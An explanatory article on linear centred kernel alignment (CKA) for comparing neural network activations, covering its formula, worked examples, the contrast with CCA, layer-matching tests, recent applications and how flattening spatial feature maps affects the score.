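# Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural network feature maps, and how spatial resolution affects it

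## Feature maps and the linear CKA formula

Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for comparing two sets of neural network activations. Both sets come from the same inputs, such as a thousand photographs passed through two networks. The score measures how similarly the two sets arrange those inputs, that is, whether photographs that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear CKA for comparing the layers of trained networks. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, counted it among the most widely used measures for this purpose.

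The formula takes a flat table with one row per sample, but image models produce activations on a spatial grid, which can be turned into rows in more than one way.

### Layers, channels and positions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output and computes new numbers from it, called activations. Each position in a layer's output is a neuron, also called a unit or a feature, and its value depends on the input.

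In image models these slots have a spatial layout. A convolutional network slides a small window across the image and computes a vector at each position. These vectors form a grid called the feature map, in which each vector represents a patch of the image. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out that the grid makes it possible to trace a feature back to a region of pixels, which is impossible once the grid is gone. The entries of each vector are the channels. Channel 5 holds the response of the same filter at every position, so the values in a feature map are indexed by both channel and position.

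The number of positions is the grid size, or spatial resolution. It usually changes with depth, and the channel count can change too. Tiny-10, one of the small networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained, takes in 32 × 32 pixel photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Its first layers keep the full 32 × 32 grid with 16 channels, or 16,384 numbers per image. The next layer moves its window two steps at a time, which halves each side of the grid and gives 16 × 16 positions with 32 channels, or 8,192 numbers. Another such layer reduces the map to 8 × 8 with 64 channels. Near the end, the network averages over all positions, leaving 64 numbers.

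A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches and represents each patch by one vector, called a token. The standard design keeps the same number of tokens in every layer. For CKA, a token counts as one grid position, and its entries count as channels.

### Why neurons cannot be compared one by one

The numbering of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one network need not correspond to neuron 12 in another. Swapping two hidden neurons of a fully connected network, along with their incoming weights and the weights the next layer applies to them, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), a permutation matrix P reorders the neurons, its transpose Pᵀ goes into the next layer's weights, and the two cancel because PᵀP is the identity. *A Graph Meta-Network for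 Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) traces the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings, and nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same one.

In a convolutional layer, this freedom applies only to the channels. Shuffling the positions would break the network because the next convolution reads neighbouring positions together. The top left corner is the same place in any two networks, but channel 12 in one has no particular relation to channel 12 in the other. Much of the disagreement over how to apply CKA to feature maps comes from this difference between positions and channels.

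*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) describes several changes besides reordering that leave a network's function intact. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the hidden activations but not the outputs. Splitting a neuron into duplicates whose combined contribution equals the original's has the same effect.

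In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) searched for the right pairing of neurons between separately trained networks. They correlated neurons across networks and looked for the matching with the highest total correlation. The paper's definition of convergence also allowed for a looser outcome, in which no single neurons match but groups of neurons span similar low-dimensional spaces. Wang and others (2018) searched for such groups, sets of neurons in two networks that can reproduce each other by linear combination. Kornblith and colleagues report that the matching groups were very small in the intermediate layers.

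### From activations to a score

CKA avoids the pairing problem by comparing inputs with inputs. The activations of one layer form a matrix X with n rows, one per sample, and p columns, one per feature. The activations of the other layer form a matrix Y with the same n samples in the same order and q columns, where q may differ from p.

The entry in row i and column j of the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ is the inner product of samples i and j, which is the sum over features of the product of their activations. It is large and positive when the two samples activate the same features strongly, and zero when their activation vectors are perpendicular. Neuroscientists call this kind of matrix a representational similarity matrix. K is n × n regardless of the layer's width, so it can be compared entry by entry with L = YYᵀ. K also doesn't depend on how the neurons are ordered, because it can be written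 as a sum with one term per neuron, as Theiss and colleagues do.

Centring comes before this step and subtracts from each column its mean over all rows. Without it, a shared offset can dominate the score. Suppose one layer consists of a single neuron with values (1, 1, −1, −1) on four inputs, and the other of a single neuron with values (1, −1, 1, −1). The two are uncorrelated, and CKA gives 0. If we add 10 to every activation and skip the centring, the same formula gives 0.98. In matrix notation, centring is multiplication by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. We can centre either the data or the Gram matrix, since (HX)(HX)ᵀ = HKH, as *SOTAlign* (2026) notes. Centring twice changes nothing, because HH = H.

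*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes centring as a translation of the data. Centring therefore assumes that two representations are equivalent if they differ only by a constant vector.

From here on X and Y are already centred. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, when one reads each matrix as a single long list of n² numbers:

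CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

The angle brackets mean: multiply the two tables entry by entry and add everything up. The double bars are the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting in language models, uses the measure in this form. The second form works with features instead of samples:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

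The two agree because a trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) does not change when one moves the last factor of a product to the front:

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖XᵀY‖²

Setting Y equal to X in the same line gives ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖, so the denominator can also be written in terms of features. CKA therefore has the same value whether we compare samples, by checking whether the same inputs are similar in both layers, or features, by measuring how strongly each neuron of one layer covaries with each neuron of the other. The choice of form depends on memory. The sample form needs n × n matrices, while the largest matrix in the feature form has as many rows and columns as the wider layer has features.

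The numerator has a name of its own. Divided by (n − 1)², it is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, which for linear CKA equals the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of X and every feature of Y. In terms of uncentred Gram matrices, Kornblith and colleagues write it as

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

There is only one H on each side because the doubled ones collapse, a step that *From Layers to Networks* (2026) spells out. HSIC grows with the scale of the activations: double every entry of X and it quadruples. CKA removes that dependence through normalisation:

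CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels here, so the CKA value is the same in papers that leave it out or divide by n² instead, as some do. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two samples are. Linear CKA uses the inner product, but the same formula works with other kernels, such as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can put more weight on small distances. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with the linear and RBF kernels in most of their experiments and chose the linear one.

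Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give a geometric account of the same quantities. HSIC is an inner product between two centred kernels, CKA is the corresponding cosine, and centred kernel distance is the corresponding distance. They also connect CKA to representational similarity analysis, an older method from neuroscience that compares tables of pairwise dissimilarities. Centring a table of squared Euclidean distances along both rows and columns gives the centred Gram matrix times −2, so linear CKA depends only on the distances between samples. Xiong and colleagues also prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator when it is estimated from a limited sample.

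The score is at least 0 because its numerator is a squared norm, and at most 1 because it is a cosine. A score of 1 means that the two centred Gram matrices are proportional, so one representation is a rotated or reflected, uniformly rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A score of 0 means that no feature of X is linearly correlated with any feature of Y. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) describes this as no dependence "captured by the kernel", a necessary qualification because linear CKA can miss nonlinear dependence. For example, if one neuron has values (−1, 0, 1) and another squares them to give (1, 0, 1), linear CKA between the two is exactly 0, even though the second is a function of the first.

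### A worked example

Let X contain two features for four inputs, with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the four tips of a plus sign. Both columns already have mean zero. Let Y be X with its first column doubled, which makes the plus sign twice as wide as it is tall.

XᵀX is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 2, and its norm is √8, about 2.83. YᵀY is diagonal with entries 8 and 2, and its norm is √68, about 8.25. XᵀY is diagonal with entries 4 and 2, so its squared norm is 16 + 4 = 20. The score is 20 / (2.83 × 8.25), about 0.86, which corresponds to an angle of 31 degrees. The Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ give the same numerator. XXᵀ has eight non-zero entries, all 1 or −1. In YYᵀ, the four entries for the horizontal pair of points are 4 or −4, and the other four are unchanged. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the products gives 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20.

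Other choices of Y, always against the same X, show what moves the score and what does not:

| Y | ‖XᵀY‖² | ‖YᵀY‖ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X itself | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |
| X rotated by 45 degrees | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |
| X with both columns tripled | 72 | 25.46 | 1 |
| X with the first column doubled | 20 | 8.25 | 0.86 |
| the same, then rotated by 90 degrees | 20 | 8.25 | 0.86 |
| X with the first column tripled | 40 | 18.11 | 0.78 |
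| X with the first column multiplied by 10 | 404 | 200.01 | 0.71 |
| X with the second column deleted | 4 | 2 | 0.71 |

Rotation has no effect because a rotation matrix Q satisfies QQᵀ = I, so (YQ)(YQ)ᵀ = YYᵀ. The same holds for reflections and for reordering the neurons. Uniform scaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it has no effect either. Stretching a single axis lowers the score because it changes which pairs of points are far apart. Kornblith and colleagues chose this combination of invariances deliberately. Canonical correlation analysis, an older alternative, is invariant to any invertible linear transformation, so it gives a perfect match even when a single axis is stretched.

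As the last two rows of the table show, stretching the first axis further and further pushes the score towards 1/√2 (about 0.71), and deleting the second axis gives exactly that value. A direction with very little variance beside a dominant one therefore has almost no effect on linear CKA.

### High-variance directions dominate

Principal components make this precise. They are the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies, sorted by how much of the variance each explains. For each component i of X, let uᵢ be the list of n sample positions along that direction, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance it explains (up to a constant factor). Write u′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ for the components of Y. The Gram matrix XXᵀ is then the sum of the tables λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, YYᵀ splits up in the same way, and the score becomes

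CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²)

The numerator is a sum over every pair of components, one from each representation. Each pair contributes its squared overlap multiplied by both variances. The squared overlap is 1 if the two components order and space the samples identically and 0 if they are uncorrelated. In the worked example, the components are the two axes. The horizontal pair contributes 2 × 8 = 16 and the vertical pair 2 × 2 = 4, so the stretched axis accounts for four fifths of the total.

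Because the variances multiply, a component with ten times the variance in both networks counts a hundred times as much. Suppose that two networks each have one component of variance 100 and a hundred components of variance 1, so that the small components hold half of the total variance. If the networks share only the large component, linear CKA is 10,000 / 10,100, or about 0.99. If they share only the hundred small components, it is about 0.01.

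The same thing happens with real representations. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They learned linear transformations that brought its representation closer to human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out. Their "naive" transformation was trained only for that goal and disrupted local structure, so only 12.2% of images kept their nearest neighbour. Their "gLocal" transformation also had to preserve local structure, and 76.3% of images kept theirs. Yet linear CKA rated the gLocal representation as closer to the naive one than to the original. The result hardly changed when they recomputed CKA using only the ten largest principal components of each representation. When they used only the remaining 758,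 gLocal came out closer to the original. Both results are correct for the components they cover, but the score on the full representation mostly reflected ten directions out of 768.

Kornblith and colleagues had found a related pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The Gram matrices of two such networks had similar effects on the largest principal components but different effects on the rest. The shared part had roughly ten dimensions in the 64-unit layer just before the classifier, the same as the number of classes in the dataset.

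### Older names for the same quantity

Little of this mathematics was new in 2019, and Kornblith and colleagues list its sources. With a linear kernel, CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976 as a way to compare data tables, and to Tucker's congruence coefficient from 1951. The RV coefficient generalises the squared Pearson correlation. If X and Y have one column each, the feature form of CKA reduces to r², so a CKA of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The term "kernel alignment" comes from machine learning, where Cristianini and colleagues introduced alignment in 2002 to measure how well a kernel fits a prediction target. Cortes and colleagues developed the centred version in 2012. Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent.

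### Two ways to lay out a feature map

Unlike these predecessors, linear CKA has to handle a spatial grid when it is used to compare feature maps. A layer's feature maps for n images form an array with four indices (image, height, width and channel), but the formula takes matrices, which have two. Klabunde and colleagues describe two ways to convert the array into a matrix.

When the rows are images, each image is one sample and its whole feature map supplies the features. One can flatten the map into a single vector of all positions and channels, or first shorten it, for example by averaging the vectors of all positions (global average pooling). When the rows are positions, each grid position of each image is a sample, and the channels are the only features. Kornblith and colleagues did the equivalent for text when they compared translation models, using the 75,804 tokens of 3,000 sentences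 as rows rather than the sentences themselves.

For 1,000 images, flattening the 16 × 16 map with 32 channels from Tiny-10 gives a 1,000 × 8,192 matrix, pooling gives 1,000 × 32, and treating positions as rows gives 256,000 × 32. The layout determines which form of the formula is practical. For the flattened matrix, the Gram matrix has a million entries, while XᵀX has 67 million. With positions as rows, the Gram matrix would have more than 65 billion entries, while XᵀX would have 1,024.

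The matrix layout determines which means centring subtracts. In the flattened matrix, every channel at every position has its own column, so centring subtracts a separate mean for each channel and position, taken over all images. With positions as rows, it subtracts one mean per channel, taken over all images and positions.

The layout also determines which feature maps can be compared, because CKA needs X and Y to have the same rows. With images as rows, any two grid sizes work, since the grid affects only the number of columns. With positions as rows, a 16 × 16 map yields 256 rows per image and an 8 × 8 map yields 64, so the maps must have the same height and width, or one must be resized first.

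## The case for linear CKA as a measure of similarity between layers

Both layouts turn a feature map into a matrix, and linear CKA is one of more than thirty ways to compare two matrices listed in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. Kornblith and colleagues argued for CKA on the grounds that a similarity score should disregard rotations and uniform rescaling of a representation, but not every invertible linear map. This conflicted with the leading indexes in 2019, which were based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

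### Why not disregard every invertible linear change?

Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for the broader invariance. If activations X feed a fully connected layer with weights W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the product XW unchanged, along with everything the network computes from it. It therefore seems that A should not affect the similarity score.

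Suppose a similarity score s stays the same when an invertible matrix multiplies its first argument. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if X and Y are n × p matrices of rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. Rank n requires at least as many features as samples.

The proof uses the fact that the rows of X are n independent vectors in a p-dimensional space. Adding p − n rows below them to complete a basis gives an invertible p × p matrix X′, and the same step turns Y into Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

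Once a layer has as many features as there are inputs, n, a score such as CCA cannot distinguish a trained network from random noise of the same shape. Centring removes one dimension, so for centred data this happens from n − 1 features. An example with four inputs and three features uses the patterns a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1), where each pattern lists one value per input. One layer has the features 10a, b and c, and the other has a, b and 10c. In the first layer, inputs 1 and 2 lie close together and far from the other two. In the second, input 1 lies close to input 4 instead. CCA gives a similarity of 1 because each set of features can reproduce the other exactly, while linear CKA gives 0.02.

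A flattened feature map can easily have more values per image than the dataset has images. For example, the first layers of Tiny-10 produce 16,384 values per image, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images.

The second objection is that stretching the activations changes what the next layer learns in a limited time, even if it doesn't change what that layer could express. In a linear model, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a principal direction of the input by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the variance along that direction. With η = 0.005, the error halves at every step along a direction of variance 100, but shrinks by only 0.5% along a direction of variance 1. After ten steps, 0.1% of the first error remains and 95% of the second. Rotating the activations has no such effect if the initial weights have no preferred direction, because training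 on rotated activations then follows the same distribution of paths.

How much a layer's activations vary along each direction also carries information. Kornblith and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 images along the first two principal components of a layer in two separately trained networks, and the plots looked similar. Style transfer relies on distances between activations, which depend mostly on the high-variance components.

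The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Raghu's argument concerns what leaves a finished network's output intact, while the reply also concerns how the network was trained. A score can't compromise by ignoring only rotations and the scale of individual features, because any invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection. Such a score would have to ignore every invertible map, and the theorem would apply again. A score that ignores rotations can at most ignore uniform scaling as well.

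### CCA and its relatives

CCA looks for a weighted sum of X's features and a weighted sum of Y's features that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The index is the mean of these correlations or of their squares. In terms of the principal components uᵢ and u′ⱼ from the formula for CKA, the mean square is

CCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / p

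where p is the number of features in the narrower layer. The overlaps are the same as in linear CKA, but the variances λᵢ and λ′ⱼ are missing, so a component that carries a millionth of the variance counts as much as the largest one.

Two variants were designed to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), from Raghu and colleagues, first drops the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then treats the remaining ones equally. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, weights each correlation by how much of X's activity lies along its direction. A simpler alternative is to predict X's features from Y's with linear regression and report the share of variance explained.

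| Index | Unchanged by invertible linear maps | Unchanged by rotations | Unchanged by uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | only if the same subspace survives | yes | yes |
| PWCCA | no | no | yes |
| Linear regression | for Y only | yes | yes |
| Linear HSIC | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes |

Kornblith and colleagues show that canonical ridge, a penalised form of CCA, links CCA to linear CKA. With suitable normalisation, it equals CCA up to a constant factor when the penalty is zero, and approaches linear CKA as the penalty grows without bound.

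### The layer-matching test

The theorem rules out some scores for wide layers, but it doesn't show that CKA works. To test whether a similarity score works, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check. If two networks share an architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, layer 5 of one should be most similar to layer 5 of the other.

They trained ten copies of Tiny-10 on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. For each layer of each network, they computed the similarity to every layer of each of the other networks on the training images, and counted a success when the corresponding layer scored highest. They left out the final layer of class scores, leaving nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

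| Index | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |

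The CCA family did little better than guessing. SVCCA did not reveal the layer structure at the 99% cut-off or at any of the others tested. Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the normalisation, so the increase from 22.2% for linear HSIC to 99.3% for linear CKA comes entirely from dividing out the overall scale of each layer.

The theorem does not fully explain why CCA failed here, because the 50,000 training images outnumber even 16,384 features. But width distorts CCA well before the feature count reaches the number of samples. For two unrelated layers, the mean squared correlation is on average roughly the wider layer's feature count divided by the number of samples. That is 0.33 for a flattened first layer of Tiny-10 and 0.08 for a layer with 4,096 features, so width alone can determine which layer scores as most similar.

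The advantage of CKA mostly disappears in a second, less discussed version of the test. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the matching on ten Transformers for English–German translation, each with 12 encoder sublayers of equal width, using activations from four points within each sublayer. Linear CKA found the right sublayer 78.6%, 95.6%, 86.0% and 73.6% of the time, against 87.8%, 87.8%, 95.3% and 95.2% for mean squared CCA. With equal widths and 75,804 tokens as rows, CCA works well and beats linear CKA at three of the four points. However, CCA cannot detect a consistent difference in feature scale between attention and feed-forward sublayers, which CKA shows as a checkerboard pattern.

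So the test gives strong evidence for CKA in convolutional networks whose layers differ in width, and much weaker evidence elsewhere. It also tests only whether CKA ranks the right layer first, which CKA can do even if a value such as 0.6 or 0.9 has no clear meaning.

### What the value measures

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) showed that CKA and CCA both measure how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over many decoding tasks.

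A short calculation makes the link concrete. Let z be a random task: one target value per input, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Fit a linear decoder from X to z with a very strong penalty on large weights. Its weights are then proportional to Xᵀz, and its predictions to XXᵀz. A decoder on Y gives predictions proportional to YYᵀz. Averaged over random tasks, the inner product of the two sets of predictions is

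E[zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz] = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩

This is the numerator of linear CKA. The average squared lengths of the predictions are ‖XXᵀ‖² and ‖YYᵀ‖², and the denominator is the product of their square roots. Linear CKA is therefore the average agreement between two heavily penalised decoders that learn the same random task from different layers. Without the penalty, the same calculation gives CCA up to a constant factor, because ordinary regression can use a direction of tiny variance as easily as one of large variance.

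The average is over random labellings of the inputs, few of which correspond to a task anyone cares about. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, accepts the readout interpretation as established and stresses that researchers never meant these measures to show that two systems share a mechanism.

A second result ties CKA to representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older method from neuroscience. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that the two give identical scores if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres its distance tables and then compares them by their cosine. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Centring removes the first two terms, and the factor of −2 cancels in the cosine.

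RSA as usually practised skips the centring, which can change the score a lot. Suppose one layer gives three inputs the values (1, −1, 0) and another gives them (1, 1, −2). The two are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances for the three pairs of inputs are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9), and uncentred RSA is the cosine between those lists, 18/54, or one third. Williams gives a two-dimensional example with about the same value, and notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower one. Because centred RSA and linear CKA are equivalent, statistical methods developed for RSA can also be used with CKA. The equivalence doesn't cover the versions of RSA that compare tables by rank correlation.

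The choice of a linear kernel also needs justifying, since a Gaussian (RBF) kernel can in principle detect nonlinear relations. Alvarez proves in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that Gaussian CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, and that the difference shrinks like 1/σ². For large σ, the kernel exp(−d²/2σ²) is close to 1 − d²/2σ². Centring, without which the result fails, removes the constant 1 and leaves squared distances, which give linear CKA by the argument just described.

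How large σ must be depends on the ratio of the largest distance between samples to the median distance, which Alvarez calls eccentricity. Experiments with small fully connected networks on 12 datasets fit the theory. With σ at least equal to the median distance, the mean relative difference between the two scores stayed below 0.1 in all networks with two hidden layers. With σ at a quarter of the median or less, it exceeded 0.2 on several datasets, and 0.7 on one. This is consistent with the layer-matching results, where the Gaussian kernel did as well as the linear one at 0.8 times the median distance and worse at 0.2. At common bandwidths, then, the Gaussian kernel adds little and requires choosing an extra parameter.

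### Early uses: width, depth and forgetting

Once researchers had a score that could match layers, they began to draw heatmaps of the CKA between every pair of layers. The first findings, from 2019 and 2020, concern small image classifiers and are now mainly of historical interest, but they set the pattern for later work.

Kornblith and colleagues made a plain convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.9% to 94.8% at double depth, then fell to 93.7% at four times and 91.3% at eight times the depth. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Classifiers trained on the individual layers stopped improving in accuracy less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that these similar layers added nothing. Networks trained from different starting weights became more alike as their width increased,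 with CKA approaching 1, and early layers approached 1 at smaller widths than later layers did. Early layers were also similar between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related 100-class dataset. In a residual network, whose shortcut connections add a block's input to its output, layers with the same grid size resembled each other more than layers with different ones.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, extended this work to residual networks of up to 224 layers and up to ten times the standard width. To limit memory use, they averaged HSIC over batches of 256 images, using an estimator whose expected value does not depend on batch size. In large networks, the heatmaps showed a bright square, meaning that a long run of layers, mostly in the last two of the three stages, had nearly identical representations. They called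 this the block structure. It also appeared in narrower networks when they were trained on less data, so it depended on the size of the network relative to its training data.

CKA's weighting by variance explains the square. Nguyen and colleagues found that a single principal component held most of the variance in the layers inside it and stayed almost unchanged from layer to layer. When they removed that component, the square nearly vanished. Classifiers trained on successive layers inside the square barely improved, and deleting residual blocks from the middle stage reduced accuracy only slightly. Yet the block structure differed between training runs, while layers outside it stayed fairly similar. Nguyen and colleagues interpreted the block structure as a sign of redundant layers, but later work has questioned that interpretation.

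Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked where a network loses an old task when it learns a new one. They trained three types of convolutional network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and used CKA to compare each stage before and after the second task. Stages near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a lot. Two interventions supported this result. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely hindered learning it, and resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights afterwards restored much of the accuracy on the first task. Replaying old examples and penalising changes to important weights, two standard remedies for forgetting, kept CKA high in the upper layers.

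But a large drop in CKA does not by itself imply forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues describe another remedy, based on orthogonal weights, that tolerates arbitrarily large changes in the upper layers. (The formula in their appendix squares the norms in the denominator, which is a misprint: identical representations would not score 1.)

Both studies used CKA to find where in a network an effect occurs, then checked the result by intervening on the network. Researchers soon made similar heatmaps for other architectures, including in a comparison of vision transformers with convolutional networks.

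### Uses in 2025 and 2026

In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) used CKA to test a common way of explaining vision transformers. These models often have an extra token, the class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. It collects information from the patch tokens through attention, so researchers read its attention weights as a map of the image regions that mattered. Some models, including versions of Meta's DINOv2, also have register tokens, which don't correspond to any patch and store global information.

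In an experiment on four DINOv2 models with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, the class token in the last attention layer was allowed to attend only to patches or only to registers. Each output was compared with the normal one by linear CKA, using photographs from the COCO dataset. The patch-only output matched the normal output almost perfectly in the two smaller models but not in the two larger ones, and in the largest model the register-only output was closer. For one image in the largest model, the patch-only and normal output vectors had a cosine of −0.0092, so a clean-looking attention map described a part of the computation that was unrelated to the result. A classifier trained on the normal output also did poorly on the patch-only output in the two larger models, which supports the CKA finding.

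Training CLIP's image encoder further on the ImageNet photo collection raises accuracy there but can lower it on sketches, renditions and other unusual images. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used linear CKA to measure how much several fine-tuned versions differed from the original model. They also counted how many of the original model's features each version still used. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

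| Version | CKA with the original | Features retained | Mean accuracy on four shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 100% | 59.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT (averages old and new weights) | 0.83 | 43% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on squared change in activations | 1.00 | 67% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT (penalises new autoencoder features) | 0.99 | 78% | 64.6% |

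CKA separates standard fine-tuning from the gentler methods, which are also more robust. However, it registers little difference near the top of its scale. The version with a simple penalty scores 1.00 after rounding, although a third of the active features have changed.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use linear CKA to help predict how well an image encoder will work when connected to a language model. Such predictions could help developers choose an encoder without training every combination. The researchers trained all 210 combinations of 70 encoders and three language models, and averaged each combination's results on 11 benchmarks. The encoders' vectors vary in length from 384 to 4,608 entries, so a predictor cannot use them directly. Instead, the researchers described each encoder by its linear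 CKA with the others, added two measures of its fit with the language model, and trained a set of decision trees to predict the benchmark average.

When the training data included scores for only eight encoders, the predicted ranking of the rest had rank correlations of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.36 with the true ranking for the three language models. With most of the pool as training data, the correlations rose to 0.81, 0.85 and 0.69. The profile of CKA values therefore contains useful information, but the paper's main method, which compares nearest neighbours and needs no benchmark scores, did slightly better on two of the language models and much better on the third, with correlations of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.83.

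Much of that method's success comes from whitening, a step that conflicts with the 2019 argument. Before comparing activations, Yang and colleagues rescale their principal components to nearly equal variance, with a small correction to avoid amplifying the smallest ones too much. Whitening raised the average rank correlation for RSA, a close relative of CKA, from 0.02 to 0.71. Kornblith and colleagues had argued that the scale of directions is information that networks share, but their evidence came from networks with the same architecture and training data. Between an image encoder and a language model, the largest directions seem to reflect mostly the peculiarities of each model.

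## Keeping location in the comparison: flattened feature maps

An object detector has to work out where objects are as well as what they are. If two layers respond equally strongly to wheels, but only one records where they are in the image, the layers hold different information. On this view, where a feature fires is part of what a layer represents, so a similarity score should depend on it. The simplest way to achieve this is to flatten each image's feature map into a single row.

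### Similarity as a sum over positions

Write xᵢ(s) for the channel vector at position s in the feature map of image i, after centring. Flattening lays these vectors end to end, so the inner product of two flattened images splits into one term per position:

Kᵢⱼ = Σₛ xᵢ(s) · xⱼ(s)

With flattened feature maps, the top left corner of one image is compared only with the top left corner of the other. Two photographs count as similar if they activate the same channels in the same places. A dog on the left of one therefore does not match a dog on the right of the other. Some other layouts avoid this sensitivity to shifts.

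The sum over positions has 256 terms for a 16 × 16 map and 64 for an 8 × 8 map, but both sums give one number per pair of images, so neither map needs resizing.

The feature form of CKA has a less obvious consequence. Let Xₛ be the matrix of channel values at position s, with one row per image, and let Yₜ be the same for position t of the other layer. The flattened matrices consist of these blocks side by side, so the numerator becomes

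‖XᵀY‖² = Σₛ Σₜ ‖XₛᵀYₜ‖²

This sum runs over every pair of positions, including pairs in different parts of the image, so CKA does not match positions between the two layers. Location still matters when we compare two images within one layer.

Suppose a layer has a single channel, a stripe detector, and two positions, left and right. Image A has a stripe on the left, B on the right, C on both sides and D on neither. The flattened rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). We can compare this layer with altered copies of itself:

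| Altered copy | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| Left and right swapped in every image | 1 |
| A single position, with the left and right values in two channels | 1 |
| Left and right swapped in image A only | 0.63 |

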